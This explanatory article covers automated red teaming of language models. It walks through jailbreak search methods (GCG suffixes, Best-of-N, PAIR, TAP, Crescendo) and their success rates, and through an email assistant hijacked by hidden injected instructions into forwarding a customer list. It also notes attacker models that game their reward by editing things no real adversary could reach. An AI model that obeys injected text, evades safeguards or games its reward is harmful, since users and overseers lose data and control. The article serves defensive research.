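# Automated red teaming of language models: why attacks keep succeeding and what that means for defence

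## What is automated red teaming, and what does it attack?

Automated red teaming is the use of programs and AI models to search for inputs that make another AI system break its rules. The system under attack, called the target model, is usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its rules are whatever its developers want it to follow, such as refusing to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, or never sending a customer's files to a stranger. When a second language model writes the attacks, researchers call it the attacker model. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each attack worked.

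Developers use automated red teaming to find weaknesses before anyone else does and, increasingly, to produce attacks for training the next model. It has become a large undertaking. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

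### Where the practice came from, and why developers automated it

Red teaming, in which some of your own people play the enemy and look for holes in the plan, is much older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces the colour to later American war games, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computing in the 1980s, with teams that probed classified systems. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up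 to that time.

Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming lost breadth when it was applied to AI. Military red teams questioned whole plans, including the assumptions behind them, whereas AI red teams mostly look for faults in a finished model. From a security perspective, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and that its practitioners should also test the parts of a product that are not AI. Automation is well suited to the narrow question of whether any input can make a system do a specific forbidden thing, but it helps much less with whether anyone should have built the system.

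One obvious reason to automate red teaming was the expense of large-scale human testing. Human testers also vary in skill, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The work can also harm testers, who spend their days with disturbing material, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that their employers owe them better mental-health support.

Automation also helps with coverage, because failures can be rare and scattered across more subjects than a small team can test. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares automated search with human experts on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities across six categories of threat, at 3.9 times the experts' rate for the same number of queries. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the comparison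 covered one small model and the software that flagged failures was right 89% of the time. The search also needed explicit constraints to stop it from settling on a few templates and neglecting whole categories.

A program can also run the same procedure against every new version of a model. This matters because an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and new attacks or further training can change the result, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

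Researchers had some reason to expect automation to work well. Through the 2010s they had studied adversarial examples, images with slight pixel changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them, and simple algorithms found such changes far better than people could. Automating attacks on language models turned out to be harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the attacker of an image classifier had the exact goal of producing a wrong label and a fixed limit on changes to the image, for example at most 8 steps out of 255 in any pixel. The attacker of a language model may type anything, and whether the answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. In 2025 both Rando and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues still rated skilled people above programs at finding the worst inputs. That had begun to change by July 2026,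 when Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers had on scenarios from a public competition.

### The target: one sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, each prediction can draw on all the earlier text that fits in the model's context window.

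That sequence contains all the text available to the model: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, the conversation so far, any web page or email that a tool has fetched, and, in many models, some of the model's own reasoning. Special markers divide the sequence into roles, which are ranked. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the system prompt takes priority over the user's message, and that the model should treat text from a tool as information and never as instructions. OpenAI researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy and train models to follow it.

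The model has to learn the ranking, though, and nothing in its design guarantees that the ranking will hold. With a parameterised query, a database engine can never run a customer's input as a command. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no such separation between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token.

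Refusal is a learned tendency too. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, which gives it abilities they want and some they don't. They then train it further on example answers written by people, and reward it for responses that people prefer. This later training makes refusal the likely continuation of a dangerous request, but it doesn't remove the ability to answer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe this as steering, which attackers can undo with clever prompts or a little more training. They note that even methods designed to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge currently fail after a few steps of such training. An attacker therefore only needs to find an input after which refusal is no longer the likely continuation.

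### Three attacks on an email assistant

Suppose Omar works at a travel agency that gives its staff an AI assistant to read their mail, draft replies and send them. In the system prompt, the agency tells the assistant to ask for confirmation before sending anything.

A user named Omar asks an AI assistant for a fake bank notice that would trick people into revealing their passwords. The assistant refuses, as its developer intended. Omar then says the notice is a prop for a play and keeps rewording the request until the assistant writes it. This is a jailbreak, which means that a user gets help the model was supposed to refuse. Omar attacks the model's safety rules, but the victims would be the people who receive the notice.

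On another day, Omar is tired of confirming every message. He types a fake developer instruction that removes the confirmation requirement, and the assistant starts sending mail without asking him first. This is a direct prompt injection. The attacker is again the user, but sending ordinary mail is harmless, and he has broken only the agency's own rule.

In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger might send the agency a booking enquiry containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the customer list to an outside address. When Omar innocently asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden instruction along with everything else and forwards the list. The attacker never uses the assistant directly, and the people harmed are Omar, his employer and their customers. NIST notes that in many such attacks the primary user is the victim.

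The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls this agent hijacking. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. The more those tools can do, the more damage an attack can cause. NIST describes a malicious email that instructs the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so that it would spread as a worm. Ye and colleagues cite research in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a person, extract data and turn on a boiler.

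People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained in a post that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Nasr and colleagues use "prompt injection" for attacks in which a bad actor turns a system against its user's wishes, while Wallace and colleagues also include attempts by users to override the developer. The categories themselves overlap, since a user can attempt a jailbreak by imitating the system prompt. It usually helps to ask who is attacking whom, because the agency can close Omar's account but has no such option against the stranger.

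### What the attacker can see and change

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. On knowledge, Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **White-box access.** The attacker sees the model's design and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can watch its internal states. The attacker can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would shift the output.
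- **Black-box access with probabilities.** The attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the model's scores for the possible next tokens. The scores can reveal that a refusal is weakening while the visible answer is still a refusal.
- **Black-box access with text only.** The attacker sees the finished answer and nothing else. This is Omar's position.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. They can also retrain it until it stops refusing, and then they no longer need a jailbreak.

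What an attacker can control matters as much as what it knows. The stranger in the example controls the text of one email but not how the mail program works. Wallace and colleagues built similar limits into GPT-Red's training. It could alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, typically saw the user's latest message and the text it would replace, and could test its attacks on the target a limited number of times. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these limits, because an attacker model will otherwise get reward by editing things that no real adversary could reach. However, GPT-Red sometimes saw everything the target had done in response, and often token probabilities too, which is more than a stranger sending an email would normally see.

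A threat model should also specify the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break within a day offers no real security. A company deciding whether to release a product may care a good deal about how much that day of computing costs, and a test designed to answer one of these questions can be a poor way to answer the other.

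Attacks also differ in how far the attacker has fitted them to the target. A static attack is fixed before the test of the defence begins, and often comes from a published collection of prompts that worked on older models. An adaptive attack changes in response to the particular defence it faces. The stranger would be using a static attack by copying a trick from a website and sending it once, but an adaptive one by signing up for the same assistant and revising the email until the hidden line works.

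An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed against. Transfer makes open-weight models useful to people whose real target is closed, because they can develop an attack with white-box access and then send it to a system that returns only text. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, with no such pattern in the other direction.

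A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. CAISI uses "universal" a little differently, for families of attacks that carry over between scenarios and models.

### What surrounds the model

Omar never deals with a model on its own, and even the system prompt can change a test result. In the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On Anthropic's own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled such requests.

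Many products add safeguard classifiers, separate models that read inputs or outputs and block whatever they rate as harmful. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers against dangerous cybersecurity uses. Classifiers make mistakes, and users can jailbreak them too. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it explained that it therefore deliberately sets them to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, people with reasonable questions get refusals. Some classifiers instead pass the question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut such switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. An attacker has to fool the classifier as well as the model it guards, though NIST warns that both may fail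 on the same inputs.

Other measures make it harder for an attacker to keep trying. NIST lists activity logs, bans, identity checks and query limits. An adaptive attacker needs many attempts, and David C suggests that failed tool calls could reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

Tool permissions limit what a model can do after an attack succeeds. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the travel agency's assistant could not send out the customer list while it was handling a stranger's mail. OpenAI gave its Atlas browser a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins, and a "watch mode" that is meant to pause the agent when the user looks away from a sensitive site. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the logged-out mode but could not get watch mode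 to start on GitHub or a banking site.

An outside tester usually tests all of these layers at once. It can be hard to tell from the final answer alone whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. Companies also update their systems without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out, so the same attack may be run against a different system a week later.

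## How does a program search for an attack?

Omar got his fake bank notice by trying a wording, reading the refusal and trying another. Most automated methods do much the same thing many more times. Nasr and colleagues break the process into four steps. The program proposes some attacks, scores them by running them on the target, selects the best, and uses the results to update how it proposes the next batch. It repeats these steps until an attack works or the budget runs out.

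Scoring candidate attacks is difficult because nearly all the early ones fail against a well-trained model. If the score records only whether an attack worked, these candidates all score zero, and the program can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search then amounts to random guessing. Most methods therefore use a graded signal of progress. Depending on the attacker's access, this can come from gradients, output probabilities or, if only the model's text is available, a judge's estimate of how close each answer came to the attacker's goal.

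Most of these methods, and the models they were first tested on, date from 2023 and 2024. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 47 published jailbreak methods and ran them on four newer models: Qwen3.7 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Over 50 harmful requests, the methods succeeded on 18.8% of attempts on average, where success meant that a judge model gave the answer its top score for harmfulness. The rebuilt attacks may be weaker than the originals, but they were all tested with the same requests, models and judge.

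### Gradient search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). This method adds a string of tokens (a suffix) to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing the suffix to make the model more likely to comply. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

The program needs a number to minimise. Zou and colleagues chose one that falls as the model becomes more likely to open its answer with a short phrase that agrees to help and repeats the request. Once the model has started that way, it will probably carry on. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them would be useless for other requests. Targeting the first word alone would be too loose, because a suffix could make a friendly first word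 more likely by changing the subject.

If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and y is the compliant opening, the quantity to minimise is

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces exactly that opening. To get it, the program multiplies together the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. L is zero when the opening is certain and grows as it becomes less likely.

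Minimising L would be easy if the input were an image, because an attacker can shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers L. Tokens don't allow small shifts, since nothing lies halfway between one token and another. Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even an attacker who changes only one token at a time has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 options to check at every step.

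GCG uses the gradient to shorten that list. It treats each token as if it could change gradually, estimates which replacements would lower L the most, and shortlists 256 for each of the 20 positions. These estimates are rough because replacing a whole token is a large jump, so at each step the program draws 512 candidates at random from the shortlist, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the one with the lowest L. Over 500 steps, producing one 20-token suffix takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations.

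In the original tests, GCG got Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to answer 99% of harmful requests and Llama-2-7B to answer 56%. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests at once. It worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama-2, which made it a universal jailbreak.

The suffixes also transferred to closed models. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes developed on open models and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. They suspected that GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna, one of those open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found much weaker transfer in *Tree of Attacks*. Of 50 GCG attacks that had worked on Vicuna, four worked on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4, possibly because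 OpenAI had updated its models since the earlier tests.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) notes that filters can also catch these gibberish suffixes by measuring how improbable the text is. Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks unreliable in 2025 and generally recommended methods that work with ordinary text.

Gradient search is still improving, though, at least for attackers who have the weights. More than 30 methods now build on GCG, and *Claudini* (2026) compared them on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safeguard classifier from OpenAI. The best one succeeded on 48% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI agents that rewrote the search algorithms raised this to 80%.

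### Random search on output probabilities

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still make progress if the service returns probabilities. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) began with a 25-token suffix and changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. They kept the change only if it made the answer more likely to begin with a chosen word of agreement. They repeated this for up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts, although one run was usually enough.

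With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o and Llama-2 on all 50 test requests and against GPT-4 Turbo on 96%. It combined random search with a long handwritten template around each request, and often started a difficult search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. On Llama-2-7B, the template alone never worked. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting from a suffix that had already worked raised it to 100%.

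GPT-4o needed more human help. The standard template failed on every request, and adding random search barely helped. After the researchers rewrote the template for GPT-4o, it worked on 72% of requests before any search. Much of the success of this nominally automated attack therefore came from people studying the model.

The method also depends on what the developer reveals. Anthropic didn't return probabilities, so the researchers couldn't run the search on Claude directly. Instead, they tried suffixes they had developed on GPT-4, which worked on 96% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet but on none to Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI did return probabilities, but these varied between identical queries. This noise, which can make a useless change look like an improvement, made the search less efficient but didn't stop it.

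*REPRO* (2026) argues that the method is impractical against most real services because it needs probabilities, a template for each model and as many as 10,000 queries per request. Published results for it on models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so it isn't clear how well it would work now.

### Best-of-N: repeated sampling of altered prompts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that doesn't learn from earlier attempts. It scrambles some letters in a request, changes capitals at random and adds typing errors, while keeping the text readable. It sends the result, has a judge model check the answer, and tries again with new random changes. The attacker needs to see only the model's text replies.

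With up to 10,000 attempts per request, this worked on 89% of 159 harmful requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered attempt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 0.6% of the time. With up to 100 attempts, the program succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues reviewed the flagged answers by hand but counted partial answers as successes. The method also worked on other kinds of input, such as pictures of text in varying fonts and colours, or speech at varying speeds and pitches.

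The method exploits the randomness in how a model picks each token. A model that nearly always refuses may still comply occasionally, and altering the request each time shifts the odds a little. Repeating the request unaltered worked much less well. Chance still played a large part, because when the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

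Best-of-N can also be combined with other attacks to succeed in fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues put many examples of compliance before the request, a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. This reduced the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) rose with the number of attempts N in a fairly regular way, close to a power law:

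−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. A fit to only the first 1,000 attempts on text predicted the success rate after 10,000 attempts to within 4.4 percentage points on average.

This regularity is a little surprising, because if one request has a chance p of working on each attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower curve to averaging over requests of very different difficulty. Within 100 attempts, a request with a one-in-ten chance will almost certainly have worked, while one with a one-in-a-thousand chance will have worked only about 10% of the time. As N grows, the easy requests succeed and the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones. If the number of requests with a very small p follows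 a power law, proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the average failure rate falls as N⁻ᵇ.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that failures start to disappear faster at very large N, which the paper attributes to the limited number of requests in the datasets. The dispute bears on Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that Best-of-N might eventually succeed on any request. It could do so only if every request had some chance of working, however small, and a curve fitted to 159 requests can't establish that.

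The nearest available result on recent models comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested a method similar to Best-of-N that also relies on random alterations. It failed on every request to all four models. The two methods aren't identical, so this doesn't tell us what 10,000 attempts with Best-of-N would achieve.

### Rewriting by an attacker model

Random changes waste most of their attempts on text that no sensible person would try. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gave the job to an attacker model instead. In their method, PAIR, the attacker model starts with a harmful goal and some advice on persuasion, such as using role-play or appealing to authority. It writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the exchange. The attacker model then reads all of this, comments on what went wrong, and writes a better prompt.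 It learns only from the conversation in its context window, while its weights stay the same. (*Red-TTT*, discussed below, changes the weights too.)

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, with three attempts in each, so PAIR used at most 90 queries per request. It got Vicuna to comply with 88% of 100 harmful requests, Gemini Pro with 73% and GPT-4 with 48%, but Llama-2 with only 4% and Claude 2 with none. A successful attack on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average.

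PAIR needs few queries despite getting little feedback because its attacker model already knows a lot about language and persuasion. It searches among plausible sentences and ignores nearly all of the 10⁹⁰ possible strings. Comparing its query count with GCG's 256,000 evaluations needs care, because GCG can run on the attacker's own computers, where the target's developer can't see it, while PAIR's queries go to the target and could show up in its logs. But a query limit that would stop Best-of-N at 10,000 attempts might not slow PAIR down.

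Mehrotra and colleagues turned PAIR's chain of attempts into a tree, in a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The attacker model writes four variations of each promising prompt. An evaluator model removes any that have drifted from the original request, and the target answers the rest. The program keeps the ten prompts whose answers scored highest and branches again from those, for up to ten rounds.

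TAP worked on 94% of 50 requests to GPT-4o, with an average of 16 queries, while PAIR managed 78% with 40. Claude 3 Opus was harder, and TAP needed 116 queries on average to reach 60%. To find out which parts mattered, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time in tests on GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version of TAP | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without removal of off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
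| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching lets the search try other lines of persuasion when one fails. Removing off-topic prompts saves queries and leaves the ten places for prompts that are still on topic.

TAP's persuasive prompts succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama-2-7B, while Mehrotra and colleagues listed GCG at 54%. The gap is uncertain because Chao and colleagues measured GCG at 2% on the same model, using different requests and a different judge.

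On the four recent models, Ma and colleagues measured average success rates of 18.5% for PAIR and 32.5% for TAP. TAP's success rate was 96% on DeepSeek-V4 Flash but between 8% and 14% on the other three. The idea behind TAP still works well when the program is updated. When Ma and colleagues had an AI agent revise TAP, its average rose to 91.5%. The revised version also reached 82% on requests it had not been tuned on, across the same four models and three others.

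Training the attacker model during the attack can also improve the method. *Red-TTT* (2026) updates the attacker's weights during the attack on each request, and reports that this raised the success rate from 55.9% to 72.4% with a budget of 120 samples.

### Evolutionary search

A tree search starts afresh for each request. Evolutionary methods keep a population of attacks, alter or combine some of them, and use the most successful to produce the next generation. GPTFuzzer, from 2023, borrowed the idea from fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. It starts from human-written jailbreak templates and uses a language model to mutate them. A model can rephrase a template and keep it readable, whereas randomly changing its letters would usually ruin it. *REPRO* gives GPTFuzzer's original success rate as 75–88%.

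A population can easily fill up with near-copies of one successful trick, which is a problem for a tester looking for many different weaknesses. Rainbow Teaming, another method in this family, therefore keeps an archive of deliberately varied prompts. Nasr and colleagues similarly sorted attacks into a grid by length and diversity, kept only the best one in each cell, and maintained several separate populations.

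In each round, Nasr and colleagues' program showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a selection of past attacks and their results, and sampled eight new candidates from it. A critic model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, and Gemini could also read the target's reply, so it had much more information than whether an attack had succeeded. The researchers also tried a simpler version with a single population. The more elaborate version did better in a few settings, but they doubted that the choice of evolutionary algorithm made much difference. If they are right, most of the search's strength comes from the feedback and the model that uses it to write new attacks.

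That might partly explain why results in this family vary so much. Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of only 2% for GPTFuzzer on their four models. Its starting templates come from 2023, and developers have had years to train against prompts like them. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used a much stronger model to write the mutations, and their search got past most of the defences they tried it on. Evolutionary search has no standard budget, since the population can keep evolving for as long as the attacker is willing to pay.

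### Attacks over several turns

In all the methods above, the target receives each prompt as a new conversation. This is true even of PAIR, where only the attacker model has access to the earlier attempts. Multi-turn attacks take place within one conversation, so the target's earlier answers can influence its later ones. In Crescendo, a method from 2024, the attacker model begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, building on the target's answers. If the target refuses, the attacker can go back a turn and try a gentler step.

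When an attack is spread over several messages, each one may look innocent on its own, which makes the attack harder to notice. The search is also harder, because the program has to find a whole sequence of messages, and when the last one fails, the mistake may have been several turns earlier.

*MT-JailBench* (2026) compared five multi-turn methods with equal budgets and the same judges. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of attempts against GPT-4o but only 18.3% against GPT-5. XTeaming succeeded less often than Crescendo against GPT-4o (59.8%) but more often against GPT-5 (25.2%). The other three lost much of the advantage they had shown in their original tests, which suggests that some of it came from larger budgets or more lenient judging.

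Crescendo has lasted better than the other older methods described here. Ma and colleagues measured an average success rate of 45.5%, ranging from 74% on DeepSeek-V4 Flash to 14% on GPT-5.6 Luna.

### The families compared

The original results in this table come from different sets of requests and different judges, so they are a poor guide to which method is best. In the column for models of 2025–26, averages over four models cover the four that Ma and colleagues tested.

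| Method | Access needed | Typical budget per request | Earlier result | Result on models of 2025–26 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | Weights and gradients | 256,000 evaluations | 99% on Vicuna-7B, 56% on Llama-2-7B | 48% on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B for the best descendant designed by people | Zou and colleagues; *Claudini* |
| Random search | Output probabilities | Up to 10,000 steps, sometimes with restarts | 100% on GPT-4o, with a hand-written template | No comparable figure | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
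| Best-of-N | Text only | Up to 10,000 attempts | 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% average over four models for a close relative | Hughes and colleagues; Ma and colleagues |
| Chain of rewrites (PAIR) | Text only | At most 90 queries | 48% on GPT-4 | 18.5% average over four models | Chao and colleagues; Ma and colleagues |
| Tree of rewrites (TAP) | Text only | About 12 to 116 queries on average, depending on the target | 94% on GPT-4o | 32.5% average over four models | Mehrotra and colleagues; Ma and colleagues |
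| Evolutionary search (GPTFuzzer) | Text only | No standard figure | 75–88% | 2% average over four models | *REPRO*; Ma and colleagues |
| Several turns (Crescendo) | Text only, in a continuing conversation | No standard figure | 67.3% on GPT-4o | 18.3% on GPT-5; 45.5% average over four models | *MT-JailBench*; Ma and colleagues |

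## How are AI models trained or directed to invent attacks?

The attacker models in PAIR and TAP don't learn from one request to the next, because their weights never change. Researchers can instead train an attacker model, so that it becomes more likely to produce attacks similar to those that succeeded. Some have also told coding agents to rewrite the attack program itself.

### Training with rewards

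*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, to write questions for a chatbot that also ran on Gopher. A smaller model classified whether each reply was offensive. When the researchers prompted Gopher for a list of questions to ask someone, it generated half a million, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a larger reward for replies that the classifier rated more likely to be offensive. The share rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply, so the training reinforced that question.

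Perez and colleagues had expected something like this, so they penalised the attacker model for writing too differently from how it wrote before training. The 40% figure came from the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest penalty, the questions drew fewer offensive replies but were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries.

Much of the recent work uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats five steps:

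1. The attacker model reads a forbidden request and writes a group of different attacks for it.
2. The target model answers each attack.
3. A judge scores each answer.
4. The program compares each score with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the attacker model's weights so that the tokens in above-average attacks become more probable and those in below-average attacks less so.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage. For attack i it is

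Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is the attack's score, r̄ is the group's mean score and σ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose the attacker model writes four attacks and the judge scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Attack | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
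| B | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

Training makes D much more likely and A less likely. B and C also become slightly less likely, even though they made some progress, because D did so much better. On a harder request, where the other attacks scored close to zero, a score of 0.3 would have been the highest.

If all the attacks in a group get the same score, for example because they all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker model learns nothing from them. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, therefore had a judge model give partial credit, and also scored the attack prompt for coherence and for sticking to the goal. In attacks over several turns, they scored the target's reply at every turn so that the attacker model could learn which messages had helped. They also found that removing a model's refusals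 doesn't automatically make it a good attacker, since it still has to learn what works on the target.

### One attacker for many goals

An attacker model learns to produce whatever its judge rewards. If the judge is a filter for offensive content, the attacker model may learn to elicit swearing and little else, which does not help a developer worried about leaked files. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to train an attacker model that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language.

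The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, suggested ways to disguise the request, and drew up a marking scheme for the judge. This produced 36,220 training prompts. The best-performing reward scheme gave 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output that the program couldn't read as an attack.

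The success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals, including some that ordinary safety filters rarely cover. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the new goals.

The drop from 85% to 29.4% exaggerates how poorly the skill transferred to new goals, because a judge model scored the familiar goals while rule-based detectors scored the new ones. On some new goals, no attack succeeded because the larger model had changed the goal so much that the detector no longer tested for it. Even so, success rose by about 51 percentage points on familiar goals and 8 on new ones, so much of what the attacker model learned was probably specific to its training. Success on some new goals also peaked before training ended.

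### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training with GRPO tended to make attacks less varied, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reported the same decline in variety in three further training runs.

Attacks may become less varied because the target learns too. In many set-ups, researchers also train the target on the successful attacks, so perhaps it blocks one trick after another until only a few are left. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by training one attacker model against a target that kept learning and another against a target that stayed fixed. In each of 24 rounds, the attacker model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests, and its reward depended only on whether an attack worked. Tava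 measured variety by using a model to represent the meaning of each attack as a list of numbers, then averaging the distance between attacks for the same request.

Attack variety had halved by round 12 against the fixed target but had fallen by only 11% against the learning target, so the target's training delayed the decline. By round 24, both attacker models had lost nearly half their variety.

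In the last few rounds against the fixed target, between 80% and 92% of attacks opened with the same four words. Over the last six rounds, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 60% of the time and the others 47%, so the attacker model was abandoning openings that worked nearly half the time.

A kind of attack that succeeds slightly more often than the others can become the most common, because its advantage compounds. If each kind multiplied every round in proportion to its success rate, one that succeeded 60% of the time, against 50% for all others, could grow from 5% of attacks to about 81% in 24 rounds. GRPO also keeps making successful kinds of attack more common, though it doesn't follow exactly this rule.

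The formula for the advantage adds to the pressure once most attacks work. If 15 attacks in a group of 16 succeed, each success gets an advantage of only +0.26, while the single failure gets −3.87. Training then strongly discourages an unusual attack that happens to fail, even if it would have worked on the next try. A similar pattern appeared in Tava's later rounds against the learning target, when attacks with the common opening had an average advantage near zero and the others had a clearly negative average.

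Tava concludes that rewarding success alone is the most likely cause, since the reward did not favour variety. But the study had only one run of each kind and didn't test what happens when the reward changes.

### Keeping attacks varied

One remedy is to reward the attacker model for varying its attacks as well as for succeeding. When Padmakumar and colleagues tried this, some runs produced attacks that were more varied and more successful on new goals, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

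Defining "different" is also hard. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attacker models can satisfy a variety reward by rewording a few strategies. Its method records the strategies found so far and gives extra reward for attacks that the record doesn't cover. Old entries stay in the record so the attacker model can't earn the reward again by returning to an old strategy.

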